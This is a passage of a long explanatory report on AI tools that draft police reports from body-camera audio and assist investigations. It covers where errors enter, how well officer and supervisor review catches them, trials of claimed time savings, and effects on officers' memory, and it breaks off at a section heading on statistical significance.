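# Oversight of AI tools in police report writing and investigation

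## How AI police tools work and where errors enter

Police forces use artificial intelligence to write reports and to investigate crimes. Report-writing programs use a language model to draft the narrative part of an incident report from the audio of an officer's body-worn camera. The officer then edits and signs it. The result is an AI-drafted report, and the model's text before anyone edits it is the first draft. Investigative programs compare a face in a photograph with a database of known faces, or search and summarise recordings and documents that would take a detective days to go through.

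Police have only recently begun using AI to write reports. In April 2024 Axon, the American company that dominates the body camera market, launched a report-writing tool called Draft One. Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024) reported the company's claim that officers in its trials saved roughly an hour of paperwork a day.

Vendors and many police bodies hold that an AI-drafted report is acceptable if a human reviews it and the software logs its use. Human review includes officer review, in which the reporting officer reads, corrects and signs the draft, and supervisor review, in which a sergeant or higher rank approves the finished report before filing. Critics doubt that these reviews catch enough mistakes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group, concluded that neither police chiefs nor outside researchers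 can meaningfully audit how officers use Draft One. Some civil liberties groups reject all AI-drafted reports, whatever the checks, and some prosecutors refuse to take cases with such reports to court, as former deputy police chief Christian Quinn noted in *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, an RTI International podcast funded by the US Justice Department. Much of the disagreement is over factual questions about which mistakes the software makes and whether the people who handle the report afterwards can notice them.

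### What a police report does in a criminal case

A police report is often the only official account of an incident, according to a white paper by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024). In Maricopa County, Arizona, courts use arrest narratives, some of them drafted by AI, to decide whether there is probable cause to hold a person in jail, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. Probable cause means a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed the offence. The prosecutor reads the same narrative when choosing charges, and a judge setting bail may have little other information. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so the two sides usually bargain over a narrative that nobody has to defend under cross-examination.

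When a case goes to trial, months or years have passed since the report was written. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains that officers who testify usually rely on what they wrote soon after the event to get the details right. Axon tells departments worried about the courts that reports mostly serve to refresh a testifying officer's memory and seldom go in as direct evidence, and that the footage remains available for checking. This is a fair description of trials, but it offers limited reassurance because few cases reach trial and an officer who refreshes her memory from a mistaken report may swear to the mistake.

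Police reports are also used outside court. Insurers use them to assess liability for crashes, and investigators study them when someone accuses an officer of misconduct. They also contribute to crime statistics. Those statistics can affect property values and city budgets, as the law professor Andrew Ferguson observed in a passage the ACLU quoted.

Before AI, the officer interviewed people at the scene, took notes, later turned the notes into a report, and waited for a sergeant to approve it. Police1's *Inside the technological heart and mind of Axon* puts the time officers spend on reports at 25 to 40 per cent of their hours on duty. The process was slow, but someone who had been at the scene wrote every sentence, which is no longer true when software drafts the report.

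### From the recording to the prosecutor

Suppose an officer answers a call about a quarrel at a house, with her camera running throughout. She talks to a woman in the living room while the television plays. She sees a broken door and notices a man at the back of the room slide something into his jacket.

**The recording.** Draft One uses the camera's audio and ignores the video. The COPS Office, the part of the US Justice Department that supports community policing, says that because the tools cannot interpret video, departments have to get officers to narrate the scene aloud in real time. The broken door will appear in the draft if the officer or the woman mentions it, but the hand going into the jacket will appear only if the officer describes it aloud in front of the man, which she may have good reason not to do.

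The microphone also picks up much that is unrelated to the conversation. Associated Press (2024) reported that in Oklahoma City, Sgt. Matt Gilmore and his dog spent nearly an hour searching for a group of suspects, and the software drafted the report from all the sounds and radio chatter his microphone picked up. Radio traffic can contain useful facts, but a report should describe what the officer saw and did, and attribute any radio remark it includes to the colleague who made it.

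**Speech to text.** After the officer switches off the camera and the footage uploads, speech-recognition software transcribes the audio. It can mishear words, or misidentify the speaker and so attribute one person's admission to another. Transcription is less reliable for people who speak with an accent or in African-American vernacular, as the Federation of American Scientists memo notes. Henne, Gretton and Samuels-Wortley raise a related concern about Australia, where police buy tools trained on foreign accents, inflections and insults. Slang is another difficulty. In the RTI International podcast, Quinn expected a neighbour's report of something suspicious to be a much easier input than an encounter with gang members.

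Axon has said that its own studies found no statistically significant racial differences in the completeness, consistency or severity of wording of Draft One's output. The company promised a fuller account of those studies in April 2024. Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that a search for that account more than a year later found nothing further. A null result reported without a sample size or method is weak evidence, because a study that is too small can miss a real difference.

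The best-known error in an AI-drafted police report came from a film playing in the background. In December 2025, a sergeant in Heber City, Utah, told reporters that AI software had produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog, because it had picked up audio from Disney's *The Princess and the Frog*. FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* broke the story, and Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) brought it national attention. Some details are uncertain. Heber City was testing two products at the time, and FOX 13 News did not identify which one was responsible. Sims' *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer turning into* attributed the draft to Draft One and added that the officer caught the error before submitting the report. However, The Park Record reported that Heber City's police chief, Parker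 Sever, told the council much the same story in late October, before his own department's trial had started. In his version, the report came from the West Jordan police department, the film was a Harry Potter film, and the report also included a magic book that granted wishes. Sever had heard the story from his son-in-law, who worked at that department. There may have been two incidents, or one story may have been retold about different towns. Either way, the error is plausible, because the transcript would have mixed film dialogue with real speech and no later step would have separated them.

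**The vendor's hidden instructions.** The software sends the transcript to a language model with instructions that the officer never sees. Anthony Berghammer, a data scientist at RTI International, explained that each vendor writes its own background prompts and guards them as a trade secret. The simplest might only tell the model that it is an expert in policing. Vendors may also fine-tune the model by training it further on police material. The prompts and training determine things a human writer would otherwise decide, such as what is relevant and what tone to take. Draft One and its rival Code Four let the user choose the level of detail, from a brief synopsis to a play-by-play. At any setting short of a full transcript, the draft the officer receives already leaves things out.

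Vendors also use this layer to discourage the model from inventing details. Axon says it calibrated the model against embellishment (Nardi, 2026, *RCMP quietly testing AI-drafted reports from body camera audio*), and police departments have claimed that Draft One does not hallucinate as ChatGPT does because it writes only what is in the audio. A hallucination is a fluent statement with no basis in the input, so the frog was not a hallucination, because the input did contain one. This kind of calibration does nothing about stray sound, since a system that keeps strictly to its transcript will report the film as strictly as it reports the witness.

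The language model writes the narrative one word at a time, choosing likely words based on its instructions and the transcript. Where the transcript lacks a detail that police reports usually include, the likely words may be false. A 2025 project at Carnegie Mellon University produced police reports with three kinds of generative AI and found material inaccuracies, according to its organiser, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists memo. In one assault case, the input recorded that nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility, but included no reason. The model added that the victim had refused transport. This was a hallucination in the strict sense, and a defence lawyer could use it to argue that the injuries were slight. Error rates in the project also varied by product and type of report, so good results for one tool on burglary reports would be weak evidence of a different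 tool's accuracy on assault reports.

The same memo gives a hypothetical example of how bias could shape such inventions. If the reports in a model's training data mention alcohol more often when a reckless driver is young, its output is more likely to include an invented mention of alcohol when the driver is young. The memo includes no measurements of this effect.

A draft can also turn a statement into its opposite. In October 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a test in which police ran Draft One on a past case. In the draft, a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that". Fradella and White (2026), criminologists at Arizona State University, retell the case in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time*. The speech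 software may have dropped the "no", or the model may have turned the denial into an assertion when it condensed the conversation. A judge reading the draft at a bail hearing would read that an armed person had a history of threats.

The frog error seems almost harmless compared with these two cases. The memo notes that it is easy to detect, but that a different film might have produced a far more dangerous error. If the television had been showing a crime drama during the quarrel at the house, the stray line might have been about a gun. The invented refusal and the reversed threat read like ordinary police prose, so a person can find them only by remembering the conversation well or playing the recording.

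AI drafts can also get the order of events wrong. Carnegie Mellon researchers gave experienced officers prewritten reports containing hallucinations, omissions and "event swaps", or events in the wrong order, and the officers missed many of these errors. A charge of resisting arrest can depend on whether the suspect pulled away before or after the officer took hold of him, and a draft could describe both actions correctly but reverse their order.

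Draft One leaves bracketed placeholders where the officer should add details, such as what a suspect looked like or the state of the scene, according to EFF. In a demonstration for the Park Record, a Heber City sergeant showed that an officer must fill in or delete each placeholder before continuing. This is a sensible but partial way to handle details missing from the transcript. The software can prompt for a suspect's description because nearly every report has one, but it has no cue to prompt for details about a hand and a jacket when nobody mentioned either. An officer in a hurry can also delete a placeholder instead of filling it in.

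**Editing and signature.** The officer corrects the text and accepts a statement that she has reviewed it in detail and would testify to its accuracy. In Heber City, she then pastes the result into the department's records database. Draft One keeps an audit trail, which is a stored record of who used the tool, when, and on what recording. An audit trail can also include the AI's text, but Draft One does not keep the first draft it generates.

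At this stage, the officer as well as the software can introduce new errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss what it gets wrong or leaves out. Quinn's example was a driver who follows the phone's directions while half knowing that the road is wrong. At a police chiefs' conference in October 2026, Eric Atstupenas, general counsel to the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, described how the bias might develop. An officer might check the first few drafts line by line, then gradually read less closely after dozens turn out to be sound. Police1 covered his talk in *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* He offered no measurements of this risk.

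An officer who reads the AI draft before writing down what she remembers has no independent account to compare it with. David Ferguson, who directs the Utah Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, argued in the Park Record that people who compare notes tend to absorb each other's observations, and that an officer could absorb the software's in the same way. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and a former officer, said in the RTI International podcast that writing is a way of thinking, and that an officer who only reviews a text will very likely remember less of the event later. Both arguments rely more on general research about memory and on intuition than on tests with police reports. If they are right, using AI drafts weakens the memory that officers need to check them.

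**Supervisor and prosecutor.** In Heber City, a supervisor must then check the report for completeness and accuracy, and the records department sometimes sends reports back. Sever expects these steps to catch any faulty reports. They would surely catch an absurd error, but a sergeant who reads only the finished text cannot tell that a woman said "no threats" where the report records threats. Prosecutors typically rely on what the police give them, and those in King County, Washington, have already found an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. Ferguson expects defence lawyers to respond by watching more footage themselves, since it would be unethical to take an AI-drafted report at face value. That would move the checking to public defenders, who have little time for it.

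A department can also check reports after filing with an accuracy audit, a planned comparison of a sample of finished reports with the recordings. The police in Boulder, Colorado, tried monthly audits. Unlike a supervisor who reads only the text, an auditor who watches the footage can find a reversed statement or an invented refusal. The auditor may also find something that the officer saw but nobody mentioned, if the camera was pointing at it.

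### The products and how far they have spread

The tools differ most in their input. The Federation of American Scientists memo distinguishes three methods: the officer types in the relevant facts, answers the system's questions in a spoken interview, or uploads the camera recording and contributes nothing until the draft appears. The third method could save the most time, but it also brings the most risk because the officer doesn't control any step from microphone to transcript.

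Draft One works from audio in English or Spanish. Code Four, a start-up founded in 2025 by two 19-year-old MIT dropouts, uses both audio and video, as does Abel, according to A&E Crime + Investigation. Truleo also sells software that analyses body-camera footage, but it seems to draft reports differently. The notice at the foot of one Arizona trooper's Truleo report, quoted by ABC15, attributed all facts and statements solely to "the officer's account". The chief of Heber City's small police department put Draft One at about $30,000 a year and Code Four at $6,000 to $8,000. By December 2025 the department was leaning towards Code Four, partly because of the cost and partly because its reports were more comprehensive.

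A national adoption figure is hard to come by. The United States has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, each of which makes its own decision, and the Federation of American Scientists memo asks the Justice Department to track use. Individual decisions give some idea of the direction:

- Heber City went ahead. By May 2026 its police were using AI report writing in regular service, and Sever told KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026) that a report which once took an hour now took about ten minutes.
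- Gilbert, Arizona, has used Draft One since autumn 2025.
- The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) began a year-long pilot in July 2025, with up to $200,000 for eight detachments in British Columbia and two in Alberta. When a spokeswoman spoke to rdnewsNOW, no report from the pilot had yet reached a courtroom.
- Phoenix started a 90-day pilot on 1 October 2026, in one precinct's patrol bureau and two investigative units. ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* lists overtime, response times and time to write reports among the things that the department will measure. Accuracy is not on the list.
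- The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, ran a 90-day trial with six deputies, kept serious incidents and possible felonies out of it, and declined to buy.

Some officers use public chatbots on their own, so even a complete list of contracts would leave out some AI use. Litigation over immigration enforcement in Chicago revealed that at least one federal agent had used ChatGPT to prepare a use-of-force report.

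Departments hope these tools will save time. In one survey, 62 per cent of officers said they spent more than two hours a day writing reports, and vendors have claimed savings of 80 to 90 per cent. Adams ran a randomised controlled trial of Draft One and found that it saved no time. When his team later asked officers in the experiment, about half believed it had saved them time. Testimony like Sever's ten minutes, or the six to eight hours a week that a Heber City sergeant reported for Code Four, should therefore be checked against measured times before a council spends money on it. Requiring officers to check drafts thoroughly may also remove any saving. Summit County considered it essential to switch on a setting that inserts obvious errors in each draft for the deputy to find, and with it on, the time savings were no longer impressive.

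Investigative tools fall into two groups, face recognition and evidence search. Face recognition software compares an image, such as a still from a shop's camera, with a database and returns a ranked list of possible matches for an investigator to review. As of July 2026, the Australian Federal Police and the forces of South Australia and the Northern Territory were using one such tool, NEC's NeoFace. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice notes that police treat its list as a means of discovery and not as evidence that can stand alone. The list is therefore an investigative lead, which may direct further inquiry but may not by itself justify an arrest. Evidence search software goes through more material than people could and flags or summarises parts of it. ProPublica reported that police in Paterson, New Jersey, planned to have Truleo review all their body-camera footage and detect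 uses of force, pursuits and frisks. Axon sells Axon Vision, a video analytics product for large stores of camera footage. Police1's *Live from Axon Week 2026*, a podcast that Axon sponsored, presented it alongside Draft One. Both kinds of tool can make errors of omission, such as leaving the right face off the list or the crucial minute out of the summary.

### What a better language model would not fix

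The published tests used older models. Draft One launched on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to 404 Media's *Here Is What Axon's Bodycam Report Writing AI Looks Like*, and that model is several generations old by late 2026. Adams limited his conclusions to what he called the first generation of language models. The Carnegie Mellon drafts date from 2025. Newer models may well invent fewer refusals and reverse fewer denials, so these tests don't establish the error rate of any current product.

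Some errors, though, do not depend on the model's quality. For example, a man might keep his hands in view in one encounter and reach for his waistband in another that sounds exactly the same because nobody mentions the movement. The two recordings yield the same transcript, so a system that works only from the transcript has no basis for writing two different reports. A more capable model could write a better account of the conversation or ask the officer a sharper question about what she saw, but it could not supply the answer. Because the omission comes from the choice of input, fixing it requires changing the input.

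Code Four and Abel have taken the obvious step of adding video. Video would help with the waistband if the camera had a clear view. It also introduces a new source of mistakes, because turning video into accurate text can be even harder than transcribing speech. Ferguson worries that software will misread faces, gestures and body language, especially those of minorities. Cameras also don't record what an officer smelled or how she interpreted a movement. Atstupenas told the police chiefs that "the language model was not there, only the officer was," and the law gives great weight to the officer's own perceptions in use-of-force cases.

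Adams proposed a different order, in which the officer starts with an outline, rough notes or a spoken account in her own words. The model turns that material into readable prose, and the officer then reviews and edits every sentence. Details that only she noticed, such as the hand and the jacket, can then enter the report at the beginning, and her account exists before any AI text can influence it. This takes more of the officer's time, which departments were hoping to save. Most of the pilots so far have begun with the recording instead, so the officer has to notice what is missing while reading a fluent and detailed draft.

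## Review by the officer who signs

The officer who signs a report is the first person who can catch a mistake in the draft, and often the only reviewer who was at the scene. She can check the draft against her memory, her notes or the recording, though her signature doesn't show which of these, if any, she used. The recording will settle whether a woman said "no threats", provided the officer plays that passage. But it won't show a hand going into a jacket if the camera was pointing elsewhere, and then she has only her memory and notes. An officer in a hurry may use none of these and ask only whether the draft sounds like the call she attended. Invented details tend to pass that test because the model picks words that are likely in such a report.

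### Features that make officers slow down

Axon builds what it calls "speed bumps" into Draft One to get officers to proofread before they sign, as its product manager Noah Spitzer-Williams explained in Security Management's *AI Meets Incident Reports*. The bracketed blanks, which the ACLU notes are in every draft, have a similar purpose. A blank shows the officer where the software detected a gap, but it gives her no reason to doubt the complete sentences around it. A complete sentence can also be invented, as the refusal of medical transport was in the Carnegie Mellon project.

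A department can also have the software plant absurd errors in its drafts, such as the ACLU's example of a flying squirrel entering the scene. Spitzer-Williams described whole paragraphs of impossible events, and said that an officer cannot sign or submit the report without first removing them.

Axon also offers adjustable thresholds for officer-written content, according to *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024). A department could use one to require officers to write a minimum amount of text. But a threshold measures how much the officer wrote, and the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. The reversed threat in the Australian test could be corrected in a few words. An officer could meet a threshold by padding the report and still leave that error in place.

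Departments have not liked the planted errors. The ACLU reports that Axon's chief executive conceded the company was getting "not-great feedback" on them. Fort Collins, Colorado, one of the two agencies that piloted Draft One, has switched them off. Sgt. Robert Younger told Security Management that the department relies instead on telling officers they are responsible for everything they sign. Fort Collins police also use the tool for every kind of report, although Axon's default settings exclude felonies and arrests.

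It is not clear how much Fort Collins gave up. An officer who skims a draft can spot a planted squirrel but will not notice that the draft has turned a denial into a threat. The Federation of American Scientists memo likewise says that planted errors may do little good if they are unlike the errors AI makes, though it adds that someone should test this. It also suggests that a department could plant realistic errors and record who corrects them. A few officers who keep missing them may need training, but if many officers miss them, the department has a wider problem. Axon's version instead holds a report until the officer removes the errors, and Spitzer-Williams said the company was not trying to expose any officer. With realistic errors, someone would also have to remove any that the officer missed, such as a planted knife, before the report went to a prosecutor.

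### What reviewers miss

The most direct evidence on officer review comes from the Carnegie Mellon exercise, in which experienced officers missed many of the errors planted in prewritten reports. One error they missed was a statement that a suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him. Such an error could change the charge, and could make an officer's use of force look justified when it was not.

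The memo acknowledges that this was a university exercise, not police work, and that nobody had trained the officers to edit AI text. It gives no count of officers or errors and no miss rate, so "many" could cover a wide range. It also describes no comparison group correcting reports that people had written. The officers were working on prewritten reports, presumably about incidents they had not attended. An officer who had faced the suspect would be much more likely to remember whether he had a knife, but she might do no better than the volunteers on a witness's exact words or on which of two quick movements came first.

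Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured this kind of failure in simulated flight tasks. Some volunteers had a computer aid that flagged events needing a response. Those without the aid caught 97 per cent of the events. Those with it caught only 59 per cent of the events it failed to flag, although their instruments still showed what was happening. The experiment is old and the task was artificial, so its percentages are not estimates of how many errors a police officer would miss. But it suggests that omissions are hard to catch because people who expect a system to point things out look less carefully for what it has not pointed out. The volunteers could see the missing information on their instruments, while an officer reading a draft has to think of it herself or go back to the recording.

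Hertfordshire Constabulary in England piloted ADA, a tool that drafts witness statements from the audio of video calls with victims of domestic abuse. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, examined the log of errors that officers kept. In one statement, ADA wrote that a man had a known history of violence, which nobody had mentioned in the interview. In another, it added clear weather and an unobstructed view, details that a court would want from an eyewitness but that this witness had not supplied. In a third, it put a threat at around 18:00, although the witness had given no time.

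Officers told the evaluators that when they checked a statement, they prioritised making sure it covered the "points to prove", the facts that establish an offence. This is a sensible way to find omissions but a poor way to find additions, because a statement can cover every point and still include invented details, such as the weather. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird observe that catching an extra detail depends partly on the interviewer's memory. In Hertfordshire the witness also read the statement before signing it, which is an advantage over an American patrol report.

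Small changes of meaning may be even harder to catch. The evaluators compared an AI statement and an officer's statement from the same interview. In the officer's version, a man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand as she called the emergency number. In the AI version, he took the phone and disconnected the call. The evaluators thought a diligent officer might rework half the text in their example, but doubted that anyone would check the phone detail under time pressure. They assessed the first version of the tool, and the developers had already removed many of the early hallucinations. But a cleaner draft can make readers less careful. On the RTI International podcast, data scientist Anthony Berghammer described the temptation to skim a report because "it reads better than anything I could write".

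### Where the time goes

Departments buy these tools to save time, so any measure of the time saved has to include the time spent on review. Many of the most striking claims leave it out. Sgt. Gilmore in Oklahoma City told the Associated Press that a report that would have taken him 30 to 45 minutes to write appeared in eight seconds. A Lafayette officer quoted by Axon (2025) made a similar claim about a report that would have taken 25 to 30 minutes. Both officers compared the time to write a report with the time to generate a draft that no one had yet read.

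Axon's own total is 2.2 million minutes saved over 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes a report. The company's account of these savings mentions a survey in which users note whether the tool saved time. According to Techdirt, neither Axon nor the Lafayette police would release information that might let critics check the company's suggestion that its final product will be better. Other departments have offered figures of their own:

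- Fort Collins appears in Axon's advertising with a reduction of 82 per cent in report-writing time. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* relays Adams's suspicion that the number rested on what officers said about themselves. Younger later gave Security Management a lower figure from internal testing, 64 to 67 per cent.
- Fresno, California, estimates a saving of 20 per cent. Its police chief acknowledged that the department has no scientific way to calculate it, according to Gov1's *Can AI help police do their jobs?*.
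- Colorado departments told Westword that the software frees 30 to 40 per cent of an officer's time. Reports take up only about that share of an officer's hours to begin with, so a saving that large would mean that they took almost no time at all.
- Someone who used the tool in Grover Beach, California, thought it saved a little time. The 24-officer department judged it too expensive at $65 per officer per month, New Times reported.

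Adams's randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, in 2024 found no time saving. He and his colleagues assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. For each of the 755 reports they collected, they measured the minutes between the officer opening it in the records system and submitting it for review. They had registered their analysis in advance, so they could not choose a method to suit the results.

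In the main analysis, reports by the Draft One group took about 30 minutes less on average, with a standard error of 40 minutes. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from roughly 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. The estimate was imprecise because durations varied enormously. Officers may have opened some reports and finished them much later. This analysis alone is not enough to conclude that Draft One saved no time.

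The team's other analyses are more informative. One used the logarithm of the duration so that a few extreme reports could not dominate the result. It showed that reports took about 2 per cent less time with Draft One, with an interval from roughly 20 per cent less to 20 per cent more. Another excluded the 5 per cent of reports that took longest and showed the AI group about three minutes slower, against a baseline of 47 minutes. A further comparison, covering 6,084 reports over a full year, also showed no significant effect. The trial's results are therefore consistent with a modest saving, but not with a cut of 64 or 82 per cent in the time an officer spends on a report.

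Vendors can fairly object that the trial timed the whole report, including the entries an officer makes for every witness and piece of property, while Draft One writes only the narrative. If the narrative took a quarter of the total time, cutting that part by 82 per cent would shorten the whole report by about 20 per cent, which is roughly the largest effect the trial could have missed. But a department that wants its officers back on patrol cares about the total time.

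The trial recorded only when a report began and ended, so it could not show where any saved minutes went. Adams and colleagues suggested that many officers already use templates and that data entry takes up much of the work. Matthew Barter, the Manchester lieutenant who worked on the study, told Proof News that officers probably also spent the time verifying and correcting drafts. Barter's explanation is an inference, though Techdirt presents it as a finding of the study. It is reasonable because the trial's training session repeatedly stressed thorough review.

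The Manchester police decided not to buy Draft One. Adams said on the RTI International podcast that the full software package would have cost more than $500,000, or 23 per cent of what the department had left after paying its staff, and that Draft One alone would have cost around 11 per cent. Manchester Ink Link's *Manchester Police testing new AI software as possible time-saver for officers* reports that the department has since begun testing different AI software.

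#### Why officers think they are faster

After the trial the researchers surveyed the officers. Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Writing at the speed of hype*, report that 48 per cent of those who had used Draft One said it saved them time. Adams calls this belief empirically false, which goes slightly too far. An average of zero is compatible with some officers gaining time while others lose it. The more telling result is that the officers who had used the tool and those who had not gave similar answers about its usefulness, its speed and the quality of its reports. Using Draft One for weeks seems to have changed opinions very little, so much of the enthusiasm was probably there beforehand. (Supervisors also thought the reports had improved, an impression that researchers have since put to a blind test.)

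Barter had another explanation, that the tool leaves officers with "a lot less thinking to do" and so the work feels faster to them. If he is right, a survey of users will overstate the time saved even when everyone answers honestly.

In Hertfordshire, too, most of the officers who had used ADA told Walley and Glasspoole-Bird that it sped up their statements, but the force's data showed that incidents took longer with it. In calls that led to an investigation, the conversation ran 6 minutes longer and the paperwork took 48 minutes longer. In calls that involved no crime, the increases were 2 and 12 minutes. Averaged over both kinds, ADA added 18.5 minutes per incident, or 43 to 67 minutes a shift. These figures rest on very few cases, and officers were still helping to develop the software while they used it. The evaluators called the evidence on productivity inconclusive and suggested that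 the longer calls might reflect more careful interviewing.

Anchorage police decided not to adopt Draft One after a three-month trial, without publishing numbers (Early, 2024, *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports*). Deputy Chief Gina Burington told the city's assembly that the police had hoped for significant time savings but had not found them. Reviewing the drafts used up some of the time officers saved on writing, and they had to add whatever they had seen but not said aloud.

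### Careful review and large savings

On some reports, careful review can take up most or all of the time that an AI draft saves. An officer who checks a draft against the whole recording spends at least as long as the recording lasts. If a report takes 30 minutes to write without AI and the encounter lasted 25, an officer who plays back the full recording saves at most five minutes, and any corrections reduce that further. Gilmore's search in Oklahoma City lasted nearly an hour, so playing it back would have taken longer than the 30 to 45 minutes he normally needed to write the report.

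Careful review does not always require playing the whole recording. An officer who reads a draft about a stolen bicycle soon after the call may remember everything that matters, and can play only the passages she doubts. Slow writers also have more to gain from AI drafts. One Hertfordshire officer with dyslexia reported "huge" time savings, while officers who already wrote well tended to save less because they spent longer correcting. The tools are less promising for the cases that take longest to write up. The ACLU of Oregon cites customer reports that Axon's product performs worse with long interviews, pursuits and traffic accidents.

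Better software could speed up checking by linking each sentence of a draft to the moment in the recording that supports it. ADA showed some of the steps behind its output, but its first version still added time. A better language model would leave fewer errors to correct, but the officer would still have to check each draft to know whether it had any. She would also be less likely to expect errors as they became rarer.

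The departments' experience is consistent with a trade-off between careful review and time saved, but does not prove it. Manchester stressed thorough review and found no time saving. Summit County in Utah turned on the planted errors and found its savings no longer impressive. Fort Collins turned them off and claims to have cut report-writing time by about two thirds. But these departments differ in many other ways, and Fort Collins measured its own results. A department cannot tell whether its officers produce reports faster or have merely stopped checking them unless it records both the time spent and the errors left in the same reports. The Manchester trial measured only time, and the memo on the Carnegie Mellon exercise gives no times.

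### What the draft does to memory

If Barter is right that officers do less thinking, they may also remember less, as Adams expects. On the RTI International podcast, Christian Quinn cited early research in which people recalled less of a text when a language model wrote it for them. His worst case was an officer telling a defence lawyer, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it."

In Utah, David Ferguson worried that the draft would change what the officer remembers. The ACLU of Missouri shares this worry and wants police to record an officer's own recollections before she sees an AI account based on the camera recording. An officer who wrongly reads that a man shouted before he stepped forward may come to remember it in that order, and her later review would not catch the mistake. The group adds that showing officers the AI account first could make it easier for them to lie. A dishonest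 officer could learn from the draft what the microphone caught and fit her story around it.

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, was suspicious of AI drafts at first but became less sure that they were necessarily a step backwards. He told Security Management that officers handle many cases in a shift and may then have to write their reports from memory, so a draft based on the recording might help them remember what happened. Gilmore's draft contained a fact that he did not remember hearing. The COPS Office also reports that drafts capture speech that officers do not recall.

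Those recovered facts are useful, but they are also the hardest for an officer to verify from memory. If she doesn't remember a remark, she has to play the recording to tell whether it was real, misheard or invented. If she signs without listening, she vouches for something she doesn't know to be true, with legal consequences if it is false.

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. They tested how an AI-generated report affected participants' memory and perceptions of the incident, and whether safeguards could reduce the effect. The participants had only read about the incident, while an officer who was there can remember what she saw, heard and did, so the size of any effect may differ for her.

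The usual remedy, which Adams proposed, is for officers to record their own account before they see a draft. They can then check the draft against an account it has not influenced.

Hertfordshire's experience suggests that this will not happen unless a department requires it. An officer there who normally took three or four pages of notes during a call took less than one page with ADA running. Officers valued writing less because they could look at the victim and think about their next question, but it left them with fewer notes of their own to check the statement against.

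Evidence that the remedy works is harder to find. Adams cited no trial of it on the podcast, and he said he knew of no evaluation of a related idea, software that questions the officer about what she did and saw. The Federation of American Scientists memo leaves each department to decide whether officers may see AI text before writing down their own observations. A useful trial would randomly assign officers to record their observations before or after reading the AI draft, then compare the errors left in their reports, the total time they spent, and what they remembered months later. The time would depend heavily on how much officers had to record. A two-minute spoken account in the car would add little time, but an officer who had to write a full narrative first would not need the AI draft.

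## Review by supervisors and accuracy audits

After the officer signs the report, it goes to a sergeant, who has the narrative and its data fields. The sergeant could also open the recording but usually doesn't. Without it, the sergeant can notice a missing phone number for the victim, a gap in the story or a search with no legal reason given, but not a reversed statement like the one in the Australian test.

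### What the sergeant has to go on

Dowd (2026), a retired New Jersey police chief, writes in *Your officers are already using AI for reports* that supervisors have for decades checked reports for completeness, grammar and legal sufficiency. A sergeant can do most of that from the text. Dowd now wants sergeants to ask whether the report reflects what happened. In his hypothetical example, a sergeant reads a well-written report of a vehicle stop that is vague about the driver's "nervous behavior". The sergeant watches the video, sees shaking hands and glances towards the centre console, and returns the report. Dowd also suggests quicker checks, such as asking the officer to describe the incident aloud or comparing the narrative with dispatch times.

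Sergeants may not have time to do more than read each report. Dement and Inglis (2023) interviewed people across Oklahoma's criminal justice system for *AI can be used to write better criminal justice reports*. One supervisor said he reviewed 50 to 75 reports a day and approved fewer than 20 per cent of them at first review. Even if he did nothing else in an eight-hour shift, he would have six to ten minutes for each report, enough to read it but not to play a 25-minute recording. His figures are one man's estimate, and many of the agencies in the study still wrote reports by hand.

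Sergeants also approve reports with faults visible in the text. Abrams and Choi, in *Prose and Cons*, studied pedestrian stops in a large American city, where officers must write a short narrative giving their grounds for each stop. The supervising sergeant checks it for completeness and compliance with the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures. Lawyers later read a random sample of 41,332 narratives and found that about a fifth gave no adequate grounds. In one of these, the officer wrote little more than that a male had been "acting suspiciously" in front of a high school.

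Those lawyers represented plaintiffs under a monitoring agreement that followed a lawsuit, so they may have been strict, but the city's own lawyers agreed with them 87 per cent of the time. The sergeants had little reason to be strict, since for most of the period officers faced no consequences for failing to state grounds.

### The blind experiment

In 2026 Adams and colleagues tested what supervisors notice in AI-drafted reports. They recruited 92 reviewers with the rank of sergeant or above, who had approved reports for an average of 21.8 years. The reviewers read from a set of 80 reports, 20 of which officers had written using Draft One, according to the ACLU. The reports came from a randomised controlled trial, presumably the one in Manchester. The reviewers did not know which reports involved AI. They produced 354 evaluations, or between four and five per report.

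The reviewers could not tell the two kinds apart. They scored 0.50 on the usual measure of detection, which is what guessing would produce. This casts some doubt on Dowd's advice to watch for suspiciously polished prose, although he had in mind a sergeant who knows how each officer normally writes, and these reviewers did not know the officers.

The reviewers also saw no difference in overall quality. A computer analysis of the text found that the AI-drafted reports were more complex and harder to read, but the reviewers' ratings did not reflect those differences.

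They rated the AI-drafted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). Adams estimated the drop at about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly from the 50th percentile to the 36th. He considers this the most important result because prosecutors, defence lawyers and juries need a report to be accurate before anything else about it matters.

#### How much one p-value can carry

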